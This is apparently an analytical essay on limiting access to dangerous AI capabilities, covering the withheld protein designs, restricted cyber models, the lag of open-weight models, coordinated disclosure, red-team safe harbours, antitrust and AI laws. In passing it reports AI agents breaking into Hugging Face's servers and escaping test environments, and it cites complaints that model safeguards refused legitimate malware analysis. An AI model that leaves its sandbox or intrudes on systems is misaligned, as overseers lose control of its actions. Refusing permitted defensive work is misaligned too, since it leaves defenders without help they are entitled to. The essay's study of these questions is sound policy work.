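Companies that make DNA to order use software to check whether an order matches a known toxin or virus. In *Strengthening Nucleic Acid Biosecurity Screening against Generative Protein Design Tools*, published in *Science* in October 2025, Wittmann and colleagues tested whether AI could redesign dangerous proteins so that the software would miss them. They produced more than 70,000 designs on a computer, based on 72 proteins of concern, and ran them through four screening tools, which missed many of the designs.

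The team found the problem in 2023 and treated it like a software flaw, first telling government agencies, the makers of the screening tools and DNA suppliers. The toolmakers spent months on repairs, after which the tools caught on average about 97% of the designs that seemed most likely to work. The team released a preprint in December 2024. Nobody made the proteins in a laboratory, so it isn't known how many of the designs, caught or missed, would really have been toxic.

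The published paper describes the weakness and the repair but leaves out the designs and some of the code. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a non-profit in Geneva, stores the withheld material in tiers of sensitivity. It checks who applicants are and why they want access before it releases anything. This is close to what the US board wanted in 2011, when no organisation was ready to manage such access.

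The people best able to fix the problem had the details early, so withholding them from others did little to hinder defenders. A researcher who wants to reproduce the result now has to apply and wait. The restriction has no end date, and it may last longer than the one on the flu papers because few people have seen the withheld data. However, it protects the designs better than the idea, since any skilled reader can learn from the paper that AI can do this. It also does nothing about DNA suppliers that don't screen their orders.

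### Access to Mythos and Astra

In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from everyone except its chosen partners, but it has since moved to withholding particular uses. It launched two products on 9 June, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported. Fable 5 was released to the public with safeguards against hacking and sensitive biology questions. Mythos 5, with some of those safeguards lifted, went to organisations that already had the preview. The current versions, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, share an underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Ordinary users therefore waited nine weeks for most of the capabilities of a model of this class, while in late November the full cyber and biology capabilities were still available only to vetted organisations.

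In June Anthropic expanded the vetted group by inviting about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including power, water, telecoms and healthcare providers. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*. Anthropic said that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Security teams and life scientists can now also apply through separate verification programmes. By default, users must let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days to check for misuse.

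Price is another condition of access. Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in credits for the first users and planned to charge $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens after that. Mythos 5.2 costs about a third as much, at $8 and $40. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced two measures for those who would struggle even at that price: a $35 million fund to help secure open-source software, and access to Mythos 5 inside the company's security product.

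Despite the restriction, a few people in a private online forum reportedly gained access to Mythos Preview on the day of the announcement, through an outside supplier with poor access controls. The Sociable's *Unauthorized access to Anthropic’s Mythos model raises AI security concerns*, which relays Bloomberg's story, says they did not use it for hacking. Every new partner and supplier adds another possible route for unauthorized access, so widening access for defenders makes the restriction harder to enforce.

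OpenAI has restricted GPT-6 Astra in a similar way. It paused work on the model a month before release because the model had triggered safety protocols, according to *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* (Fadilpašić, 2026). On 1 September OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top level in its safety framework, and two days later it began a staggered release. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and only a small group of testers can use the full capabilities.

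Defenders who need more can apply to Daybreak, OpenAI's access programme, which has had two tiers since August. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders general-purpose models for tasks such as finding flaws, analysing malware and responding to attacks. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) describes the model in this tier as lacking OpenAI's system-level cyber guardrails, while OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* describes it as having safeguards tailored to defensive work. Daybreak Red adds models trained specifically for security research, which can confirm that a flaw is exploitable.

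In November OpenAI gave a limited number of Daybreak Red customers a new model. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes it as trained to stay within the scope that researchers set. Its users face stricter identity checks and closer monitoring, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026). As an indication of what such access is worth, the same article reports that the model found at least 81 new flaws in the Firefox browser, and that a $1.2 million search of the Linux kernel led to patches for 948 potential problems, or roughly $1,300 each.

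### What it costs other defenders

Many defenders outside these programmes say that the safeguards get in their way. Axios reported in August that they faced high refusal rates across the leading models. A request to take apart a piece of malware can look the same whether it comes from the criminal who wrote it or from the victim.

After OpenAI's agents broke into its servers, Hugging Face tried to reverse-engineer the attack, but the safeguards on closed models such as Claude Opus and Fable misclassified the work as an attempted exploit and blocked it. The company used open-weight models instead, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Restriction had not stopped OpenAI's own agents from attacking, and it slowed Hugging Face's response.

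*The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026) is named after this handicap and argues that security teams need defensive AI that can keep pace with attackers who face no such limits. Bianco writes for Talos, the security research arm of Cisco, which was one of the first Mythos partners, so the complaint also comes from a firm that Anthropic included. Joining a programme doesn't necessarily remove the handicap either. Some researchers say that the limits on Daybreak Blue leave them worse off than attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed, according to The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch.

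These complaints come from people who would benefit from looser rules, and nobody has published figures on how many investigations the refusals delayed or how much damage followed. An example with invented numbers shows the likely pattern. Suppose an organisation with a restricted model fixes 10% of its remaining flaws each month, while one without it fixes 3%. If attackers get an equivalent model after five months, the first organisation will have fixed 41% of its flaws and the second 14%. Restriction helps the excluded organisation only by postponing the attack, unless the partners' repairs also reach the software it uses. That is a good argument for starting with the makers of widely shared software, as Anthropic did.

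### How long does a restriction last?

Restricting a model loses most of its effect when an open-weight model can do the same things. In 2024 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the task (cited in Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, *Beyond the Binary*, 2025). By May 2026 Epoch estimated the lag at about four months. In July Britain's AI Security Institute estimated it at four to seven months for cyber tasks.

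With a lag of four to seven months, open-weight models would have matched Mythos Preview between early August and early November 2026, counting from the announcement in April. With the same lag, they would match Astra between early January and early April 2027.

The shorter estimate fits one test of Mythos well. In August the Chinese company Z.ai released an open-weight model, GLM-5.3, and Anthropic tested it on a set of flaws in part of Google's Chrome browser. Kumari's (2026) *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* reports that it built a working exploit in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. The difference could be due to chance. Only two months earlier, Anthropic had expected many other companies to need 6 to 12 months to build a model of this class, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 150 organizations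 in more than 15 countries*.

One benchmark can't show that two models are equally dangerous. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in warning about open models, because it sells closed ones. But the result is awkward for Anthropic too, because it implies that the company's own restriction was losing its effect after four months.

Tests by another company, Vals, support the same conclusion. On simulated corporate networks, an open DeepSeek model completed 73% of hacking tasks on average and OpenAI's restricted cyber model completed 81%, according to The Geek's Russian-language report *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*. The open model cost $2 to $3 per attack to run, compared with $17 to $46 for a closed OpenAI model, GPT-6-Sol.

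Restricted models keep improving, however. Anthropic reported that scores on CyScenarioBench, a cybersecurity benchmark, rose from 61.7% with Mythos 5.1 to 76.3% with Mythos 5.2. If defenders get each new model first, they can stay a few months ahead of attackers indefinitely. That lead would help a company that installs patches within weeks a lot, but it would be much less useful to a hospital whose equipment goes years without an update.

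### Why one secret can outlast the lag, or leak at once

The lag between closed and open models is based on average performance across many tasks, so a particular secret may come out sooner. Somebody may steal or leak it, as happened with the weights of Stable Diffusion. A rival with a closed model may find it long before any open model could. A weaker model may also find it by luck or after many cheap attempts, particularly if an announcement has shown roughly where to look.

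Other secrets stay secret for much longer than the lag. Rivals may not think to look for them, or may look and make a mistake, as Bothe did with graphite. Even a capable model cannot reconstruct the results of a laboratory experiment that nobody else has run. Developers of open models may also have tuned them for the tests used to measure the lag, in which case the models are further behind on everything else.

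The number of secrets matters too. Suppose there are 1,000 unpatched flaws, each with a 5% chance every month that an attacker finds it independently. Any particular flaw has about an even chance of still being secret after 13 months, but attackers will find about 50 of the 1,000 in the first month and about 185 within four months. A company that holds thousands of findings, as Anthropic did in April, should therefore expect attackers to find some of them almost at once, even if most stay secret for a year.

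The age of the work also matters, because withholding information is less effective once others can reproduce the work. When OpenAI announced GPT-2, the methods behind it were already public and the remaining obstacle was money. After releasing the smaller versions, OpenAI conceded that withholding the rest would no longer work, because motivated people could reproduce it.

### The unilateralist's curse

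Szilard's plan failed because of one group in Paris, and OpenAI's delay ended early because of two students. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) described the general problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. When several groups can each act alone, and each judges separately whether acting would do good, the group that most overestimates the benefits will tend to act first, however careful the others are.

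Suppose that ten groups have the same dangerous result, that publishing it would do more harm than good, and that each group independently has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding to publish. The chance that all ten hold back is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so there is a 65% chance that at least one publishes. With five groups the figure is 41%, and with twenty it is 88%. To reduce the risk for ten groups to 10%, each would have to cut its error rate to about 1%.

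The groups' errors are unlikely to be fully independent. If all ten relied on the same risk assessment, they would all be right or all be wrong, and the chance of publication would be only 10%. For ten such groups, the chance is probably between 10% and 65%. But there may be more than ten groups. Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich, spent about 200 hours trying to copy GPT-2 in 2019 and thought that most people who had studied AI to his level could have done the same.

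Leahy's case also illustrates the simplest remedy, talking before acting. In June 2019 he announced that he would publish his copy unless somebody changed his mind. OpenAI's policy head called him to explain the possible misuses, which persuaded him only a little. Then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of superintelligent AI, argued that GPT-2 itself was fairly harmless but that the field needed a habit of letting developers take their time. Leahy agreed at once and kept his model private. The copy also turned out to be much weaker than he had believed, so keeping it private withheld less than it seemed to. The Brown students emailed some of GPT-2's creators for technical advice but received no reply, and they never discussed their plans with OpenAI's policy team.

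A group that can't talk to other groups can still treat their silence as evidence. Suppose that publication is equally likely to be good or bad and that every group judges correctly nine times in ten. If a group favours publishing but learns that one other group has looked at the same result and declined, it should consider benefit and harm equally likely. If two others have declined, harm is nine times as likely as benefit. Silence is evidence of harm only if the other groups had the result and decided against publishing, and they may just have been slow.

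The third remedy is to let a vote or a recognised authority decide. If the ten groups in the example publish only when at least six of them favour it, the chance of a wrong decision falls from 65% to about 1 in 7,000. This is the argument for bodies such as Breit's committee, although somebody still has to persuade every group to accept such a body's decisions.

But the same arithmetic applies when any one of the ten groups can block useful work. If each has a 10% chance of wrongly objecting, there is a 65% chance that at least one does and the work stays secret. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recognise this reversed form of the curse. A majority vote guards against both wrongly publishing and wrongly withholding, whereas a norm of never being the first to publish guards only against wrongly publishing and gives the most nervous group a veto. Voters can also change their minds. The flu board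 did so within four months, though a third of its members still dissented on one of the papers.

Deference therefore makes most sense when publication can't be undone and waiting does little harm. Publishing model weights usually can't be undone, but the harm from waiting depends on how badly defenders need the weights.

### Openness, racing and power

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom expected openness to do mostly good in the short run because it spreads useful technology faster. He worried about the longer term, when developers come close to building very powerful AI. If they share their code and scientific results, they will be nearly level with each other, and a developer that stops to make its system safe may lose the race.

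A leading developer that is 12 months ahead and needs 6 months for safety work can do the work and still finish first. If openness has cut its lead to 3 months, doing the work would leave it 3 months behind. It may then skip the work, or do only the parts that don't slow it down.

Openness about capabilities may make racing worse even if developers share no code. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled teams that can each move faster by neglecting safety. The danger rose with the number of teams and with how much they knew about one another's capabilities. The model assumes that the first team to finish takes the whole prize, and the effect would be weaker if several could share it. Bostrom still favoured openness about safety methods and developers' goals, since both help rivals to act responsibly. He also accepted that openness makes it harder for one company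 or country to monopolise the technology.

The argument for limiting open weights rests more on misuse. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, accept that open release has so far done much more good than harm in software and AI, but they expect some future models to be too dangerous for it, at least at first. Users of open weights can remove the safeguards and train the model to do new things. If the developer later fixes a fault, it can't make anyone install the corrected version, and malicious users have a reason not to. Özcan and colleagues cite research showing that well-meaning users can also weaken a model's safety training by accident when they adapt the model to a new task. Licence terms offer little protection. For example, Chinese military researchers allegedly used Meta's models even though the licence prohibited it.

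Opponents answer that restriction puts a few companies in charge of a technology that everyone will depend on. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter in July 2026 urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights. The companies argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that openness lets more people find and fix faults. Anthropic did not sign. Both sides have money at stake, since Nvidia sells chips to anyone who wants to run models and Anthropic sells access to models that nobody else can run.

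Events in June showed how much power controlling access can give. A US government order cut off Mythos 5 shortly after its launch, and organisations that had come to rely on it could do little about losing it. According to Constantin's *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders* (2026), officials then cleared the model for trusted defenders but kept the restrictions on Fable 5. Anthropic described the first customers to regain access as a set of US organisations. A foreign hospital or water company could not have lost an open-weight model in this way, because it would have had its own copy.

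Secrecy can also serve a company's image. Hindustan Times' *Project Glasswing aims to secure the world’s software, and Anthropic’s mythology* compares the Mythos announcement to GPT-2's and asks whether calling a model too dangerous to release has become a marketing technique. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, was OpenAI's research chief when it announced GPT-2 in 2019. The test results for Mythos are much stronger evidence of danger than anything OpenAI had for GPT-2, and Britain's AI Security Institute produced some of them independently. But the suspicion is reasonable when the public has to take most of a company's claims on trust.

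The same secrecy can hide poor safety work. In early June, Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards strong enough for a general release. Within about a week, it put Fable 5 on general release. The new safeguards may well have been good enough, but customers had no time to check this themselves.

Publishing the weights would not have solved that problem either. Özcan and colleagues point out that Meta released its most advanced open-weight models in 2025 without a public assessment against its own safety framework. Outsiders could download and test the models, but they could not see what Meta had tested or found. As a substitute for open release, Seger and colleagues recommend giving researchers and auditors controlled access to a model whose weights stay private. They doubt that all developers will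 do this voluntarily, so they want governments to be able to enforce it.

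## What can institutional reform achieve, and what holds it back?

Auditors can examine a private model only if its developer agrees or the law requires access, and their findings reduce risk only if somebody acts on them. Different constraints block different parts of this process, so each constraint needs its own reform. Most laws on advanced AI date from 2024 or later and have had little time to produce results, so some of the best evidence on institutional reform comes from aviation, nuclear security and pollution control.

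### Reporting dangerous capabilities in confidence

Developers usually learn what a new model can do before anyone else. If they announce a dangerous capability, attackers learn of it at the same time as hospitals and power companies, but if they keep quiet, nobody prepares. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposes an option between the two, modelled on how researchers report software flaws.

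A developer or outside researcher who finds a dangerous capability would send the evidence to a coordinator inside the US government. The coordinator would pass important reports to agencies and companies that can respond before the public learns of the capability. Agencies could protect infrastructure, developers could restrict the capability, and firms that rent out computing power could tighten their security. In one of the paper's examples, a developer finds before release that its model is good at hacking and works with the government to use that skill for defence. Anthropic did something similar with Mythos almost two years after the paper, but chose the recipients itself.

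Such a scheme needs a clear definition of what to report, and many of the experts whom O'Brien and colleagues interviewed thought the existing definitions too vague. With a vague definition, companies that fear punishment for staying silent may report everything, while those that fear losing legal protection may report too little. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 of 200 monthly reports matter and the coordinator's staff can examine only 50. If they choose at random, they will see two or three of the ten on average. O'Brien and colleagues therefore recommend a common scale for ranking reports by urgency.

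In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) propose what information developers should report and to whom. Only the government would learn about a developer's current and upcoming training runs. The government, other developers and independent experts would all receive test results, descriptions of safeguards, and reports of accidents, near misses and evidence of dangerous capabilities. The boundary between what to share widely and what to restrict is sometimes unclear, because a new method for making a model follow instructions is both a safeguard and a commercial advantage.

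Under their principle of reciprocity, only developers that contributed such information would receive it. This rewards joining, but a developer that stays out may get no warning of a fault its model shares with others. An exception for urgent faults would fix that without much weakening the incentive to join.

Kolt and colleagues also say that a government body needs secure storage, technical skill, the power and resources to respond, and independence before it can use the reports. The small US testing centre would struggle to meet these requirements. Reports can also fail to pass from one agency to another. Shapiro and Siegel surveyed 186 homeland security officials, some of them from industry. About two-thirds said that the use of labels restricting unclassified information had grown since 2000, and five said it had shrunk.

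The EU already requires developers to report serious incidents, with mixed results so far. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said that the companies had filed reports but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture. It had learned of some cases from the press. On 6 November its AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred and which had happened in Europe. Virkkunen added that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing, in which case regulators can't get that information by requiring reports.

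Telling the right people in private may also achieve nothing. Wein and Liu briefed officials and the dairy industry about the weakness in the milk supply months before they published. Shapiro and Siegel argue that the health department's attempt to stop the paper made sense only if the government knew that the industry still had not fixed the problem. If so, confidential reporting had failed by then, because the people warned had not acted.

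### Protecting outside testers

Outside researchers find faults that a developer has missed or would rather not look for, but many AI services forbid the prompts needed to test them. In January 2024 the artist Reid Southen and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus reported that the image generator Midjourney produced near copies of film stills. Midjourney had banned Southen after his first results and banned him again when he opened a new account to continue.

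Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) asks developers to make two promises to people who do research in good faith and follow the developer's rules for disclosing flaws. The developer would not sue them (a legal safe harbour) or suspend their accounts (a technical safe harbour).

Keeping the second promise is harder, because a researcher's prompts can look like a criminal's. State-backed hackers have posed as a security firm to get Claude's help. Longpre and colleagues suggest that trusted outside bodies, such as universities, could vet researchers in advance, or that suspended users could appeal to someone independent. Longpre and colleagues don't want developers to choose all the testers, since a developer may favour those who are unlikely to embarrass it.

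The proposal removes penalties but doesn't guarantee access, since a model may still refuse the researcher's questions. A company's promise also doesn't bind prosecutors or copyright owners. In 2022 the US Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security researchers under the main federal hacking law, but somebody who tests a chatbot for racial bias may not count as a security researcher. In 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend an exemption for AI testing from the law against breaking digital locks, because it thought most of the researchers' difficulties came from elsewhere, including the companies' terms of use. This supports asking companies to change those terms, though they can withdraw a voluntary promise.

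### What rival laboratories may tell each other

A fault in one model often affects others, so developers have good reason to warn their rivals. US law bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. EU law has a similar ban, with an exception for some agreements that benefit consumers. Companies can still discuss safety under both laws, but the legal risk depends on what they share and agree to do.

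Technical warnings are the safest kind of information for competing developers to share under competition law. In 2014 the two US competition authorities said that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to break the law, and in 2015 Congress gave such sharing an explicit exemption that would expire unless renewed. By the same reasoning, developers should usually be able to exchange test methods, reports of accidents and descriptions of attacks on their models. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, agreed in 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities.

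Talking about prices, release dates or unreleased products is much riskier, because it can help companies stop competing. The division Kolt and colleagues propose would avoid some of this danger, since details of upcoming models would go to the government and not to rivals.

An agreement between laboratories to slow down is the hardest case, because it may violate antitrust law. A US society of engineers once forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected this defence, holding in effect that competitors cannot justify such a restriction by claiming that competition itself is dangerous. If laboratories agreed to delay their next models and defended the agreement on similar grounds, they might lose too.

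Each laboratory can still slow down alone, and all of them can lobby for a law that would slow everyone. Congress could also exempt safety agreements from antitrust law, but a broad exemption would be easy to abuse. For example, companies might agree to withhold a cheap, fairly harmless model on supposed safety grounds and keep charging more for their existing products. A safer exemption would cover only named dangers and require a public authority to approve each agreement.

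### Legal authority over developers

In the EU, developers of general-purpose models have had to keep technical documentation and publish a summary of their training data since August 2025, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Stan reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) that the Commission has only been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore face a fine of up to €600 million.

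The AI Office used its powers quickly. Mätzler says in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Virkkunen said they covered how companies use external experts to test their most capable models and how they monitor models already on the market. The companies answered, which is some progress since the dispute over Mythos in the spring, but answering a questionnaire is much less of a burden for a company than letting officials run their own tests.

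The summer's incidents also exposed a gap in the law. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, and the AI Act generally exempts research and testing done before a product reaches the market. According to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, specialists think the Act therefore doesn't apply, while a Commission official argues it can apply when a model escapes from its test environment and affects the European market. When the article appeared, the Commission had found no breach and imposed no penalty.

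If the specialists are right, the EU has little authority during the stage when a developer first discovers a dangerous capability, which is also when both companies' agents escaped. Amending the Act to cover dangerous tests would close this gap, but it would also put some ordinary research under supervision.

California has taken a lighter approach. Its SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, though they can redact secrets, and to follow what they publish. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who report a catastrophic danger, which removes one reason to stay quiet. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. That is little for a company with billions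 in revenue, though a lawsuit could also hurt its reputation.

New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Neither state law gives officials anything like the EU's power to keep a model off the market. Both laws mainly address a lack of information, and they help most if customers, courts or other governments act on what developers disclose.

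### How slow is reform?

The table lists when legislators proposed and passed each law and when its duties began.

| Law | Proposed | Passed | Duties begin | Months from proposal to duties | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | April 2021 | May 2024 | August 2025 | 51 | Powers since 2 August 2026, first formal requests on 24 August |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | April 2021 | May 2024 | December 2027 and August 2028 | 79 for the first group | Only after the duties begin |
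| California SB 53 | January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 | 12 | The attorney general can sue from January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | March 2025 | June 2025, signed in December | January 2027 | 22 | Only after the duties begin |

These figures are not quite comparable. Kolt and colleagues point out that early drafts of the EU law did not cover general-purpose models at all, so 51 months overstates how long legislators spent on them. California's figure understates the effort because it leaves out SB 1047, a stricter bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Counted from that bill, the figure is about 23 months.

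Rules can be delayed even after a law passes. The EU's duties for high-risk AI cover systems used in areas such as hiring, credit and critical infrastructure. They were due to start in August 2026, but legislators postponed them because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up national authorities. Legal 500 notes that systems already on the market when the duties begin will be exempt unless their design later changes significantly. Companies can therefore avoid the duties by launching early, so a postponement may permanently weaken the rules for some products.

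New bodies also take time to organise. The forum that advises on the AI Act held only its second meeting on 16 November, when it elected its co-chairs and adopted its rules of procedure (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

Open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking by four to seven months, which is shorter than even California's 12 months. A legislature that reacts to a particular model will almost certainly finish after other models can match it. Delay does less harm when the reform creates a general power before anyone needs it. For example, a regulator that can already inspect any sufficiently capable model doesn't need a new law for the next one.

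Executive orders are faster than legislation because they don't need a vote in Congress, but for the same reason a later president can easily revoke them. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report on their most powerful models, including the results of safety tests. The initial threshold was 10^26 computing operations used in training, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on genetic sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, less than 15 months later.

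### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Dario Amodei proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers should host embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company and can follow a model during development. An embedded evaluator might notice that a team skipped a test or that an agent had left its test environment, whereas a visiting auditor sees a finished product and whatever records the company selects. Anthropic committed to hosting embedded evaluators, and OpenAI said it would match the commitment.

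Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord with President Trump on 29 September. They agreed to maintain internal controls, engage an external auditor and make a board committee responsible for safety. The Associated Press called this self-policing in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and has no legal force of its own. But US consumer law prohibits deceptive claims, so a company that advertised its compliance and then ignored the accord might still face legal action.

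An evaluator's independence depends heavily on who chooses and pays them. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested this in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors*, a randomised trial of pollution audits in Gujarat, India. Factories normally hired their own auditors, who often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was really above it. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other people repeat some measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory was within the limit, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

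The trial is the best evidence here that independent scrutiny changes behaviour as well as paperwork, but the regulator in Gujarat could punish factories that broke pollution limits, and the accord has no comparable limit or penalty. Pollution is also easier to measure than the danger of an AI model, so a second auditor of a model might honestly disagree with the first.

Evaluators who work inside a company may start to defer to it. After the 2008 financial crisis, a review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that its supervisors were too deferential to the banks where they worked. One person told the reviewers that this had become visible within three weeks. The US nuclear regulator also stations inspectors at power plants, but it employs them itself and limits how long they stay at one site. Embedded AI evaluators would need similar protection and the right to report a serious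 danger to the government without the company's approval.

### Immunity and industry influence

Legal protection can make companies both more honest and less careful, a dilemma that Moteff and Stevens saw in infrastructure security. Shapiro and Siegel explain the underlying incentive with the example of a chemical plant. If terrorists attack it, the owner pays for repairs, while other people bear most of the medical bills, the clean-up and the lost business.

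Suppose, with invented numbers, that a successful attack does 100 units of damage, of which 20 fall on the owner. A better fence costs 3 and cuts the chance of a successful attack from 10% to 5%. It prevents an average of 5 units of damage, so it is worth building, but it saves the owner only 1. An owner who is liable for all the damage will build the fence, while one with immunity for the damage to others will be willing to report the weakness but won't fix it.

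Aviation has a partial solution. Since 1976, US pilots have been able to report mistakes to NASA, which removes their names and passes on the lessons. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the aviation regulator normally waives the penalty. The protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes, so pilots still have strong reasons to avoid a crash. Anonymity would be harder to preserve in AI, where a description of a powerful model may identify its developer.

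Companies can also influence what a regulator requires. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's threat standard, called the design basis threat, describes the attackers that a power plant must be able to defeat. When the commission revised the standard after September 2001, its own specialists recommended additions based on what terrorists had shown they could do. The industry objected to including some weapons, partly because of the cost of defending against them. The final standard was tougher than the old one but left some of those weapons out.

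The GAO reviewed the process in 2006. Officials at the regulator said they had made the changes after further analysis of intelligence, and the GAO did not show that this was false. But it concluded that the way they had consulted the industry made it look as if the standard reflected what companies thought was reasonable to defend against, not just the threat.

Cost is a legitimate reason not to require a defence. No private guard force can defeat an army, so somebody has to decide where its responsibility ends. But threats that are too expensive for a company to defend against should still be included in the description of the danger. Otherwise, the government may not realise that it needs to provide the missing defence itself. An AI regulator could have one team describe what attackers can do and another decide which safeguards companies must pay for. It could then publish, at least in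 outline, which threats nobody is required to defend against.

### Should general reform come first?

The reforms described so far deal with AI directly, but some people would rather improve how governments make decisions about the future in general. *Longtermist Institutional Reform*, a paper by Tyler John and William MacAskill, proposes research bodies inside government, assessments of how policies will affect later generations, and citizens' assemblies that represent people not yet born.

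Founders Pledge's *Longtermist institutional reform report* makes the case for institutional reform. Politicians face elections every few years, so they gain little from preventing a disaster that may come decades later. They may also lack knowledge about the future, or care less about it. A reform that corrected these problems would help with pandemics and nuclear war as well as AI. It might also keep helping long after a single safety project had ended, because institutions can last for centuries. Iceland's parliament dates from 930, and Al-Azhar University in Cairo from 970.

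Such examples are weaker evidence than they seem, because people forget the many institutions that didn't survive. An institution can also outlast its founders' purpose. Al-Azhar began as a Shia institution and is now a leading centre of Sunni learning. Bodies that represent future generations can be fragile too. Israel's parliament created such a commission in 2001 and let it lapse when the first commissioner's term ended in 2006.

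A more practical objection appears in the comments on Karnofsky (2022), *Racing through a minefield*, a post about how a cautious developer should behave when less cautious ones are close behind. A reader suggested that prediction markets, better voting systems and other new institutions might help society handle AI. The person who replied, probably Karnofsky since he mentions his own work on AI strategy and safety standards, agreed that better institutions could help but gave two reasons for working on something else. Advanced AI may arrive before such reforms take effect, and the long-run effects of a general reform, such as a new voting system, are very hard to predict as circumstances change.

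How much the delay matters depends on when the risk occurs. Suppose a reform takes three years to start working and then removes a fifth of the remaining risk. If the risk is spread evenly over 20 years, the reform covers 17 of them and removes 17% of the total. If three-quarters of the risk falls in the first three years, the reform removes only 5%. A permanent reform could still be worth more than a quick temporary one, provided humanity survives those first years.

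The objection about unpredictable effects is a serious one for general reforms. Founders Pledge concedes that their value is very hard to establish, and that it doesn't know how much short-term thinking harms the future or how much reform would change policy. It also notes that before COVID, experts considered Britain among the countries best prepared for a pandemic, yet its response fell short of expectations. A new voting system would affect the outcome that matters even less directly than a pandemic plan does.

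Neither objection applies as strongly to narrow reforms. A rule that auditors may not depend on the companies they audit has a fairly predictable effect, and California's law took a year. The reply similarly recommends first finding the specific measures that would reduce the largest risks, and then asking which institutional changes would help governments adopt them. That seems the better use of effort for anyone who expects very powerful AI within a few years. General reform is reasonable long-term work for people who think the danger will last for decades.

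### Powers that outlast the emergency

A lasting reform can also make a bad decision permanent, especially if legislators pass it in a crisis. After the September 11 attacks, the White House told US agencies to withhold records whenever the law gave them grounds. A later order extended the government's secrecy rules to scientific, technological and economic matters connected with defence against terrorism. Shapiro and Siegel report that agencies eventually had more than 100 categories of information that was sensitive but not officially secret. In 2008 the House of Representatives passed three bills to encourage openness, but none became law.

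Officials can also use a power far more broadly than legislators intended. Congress passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the September 11 attacks. The National Security Agency later relied on one section of it to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. The public learned of this only through a leak in 2013. A federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that the law had never authorised the programme. An official oversight board had already found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation.

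A power to inspect, delay or switch off AI models could go wrong in similar ways. A government might use it to punish a developer that had criticised it, or to reserve a capability for its own agencies. The US government already used such a power in June, when it cut off Mythos 5. Large developers might also capture the regulator and press for rules that they can afford and smaller rivals can't, which would reduce competition and perhaps make AI no safer.

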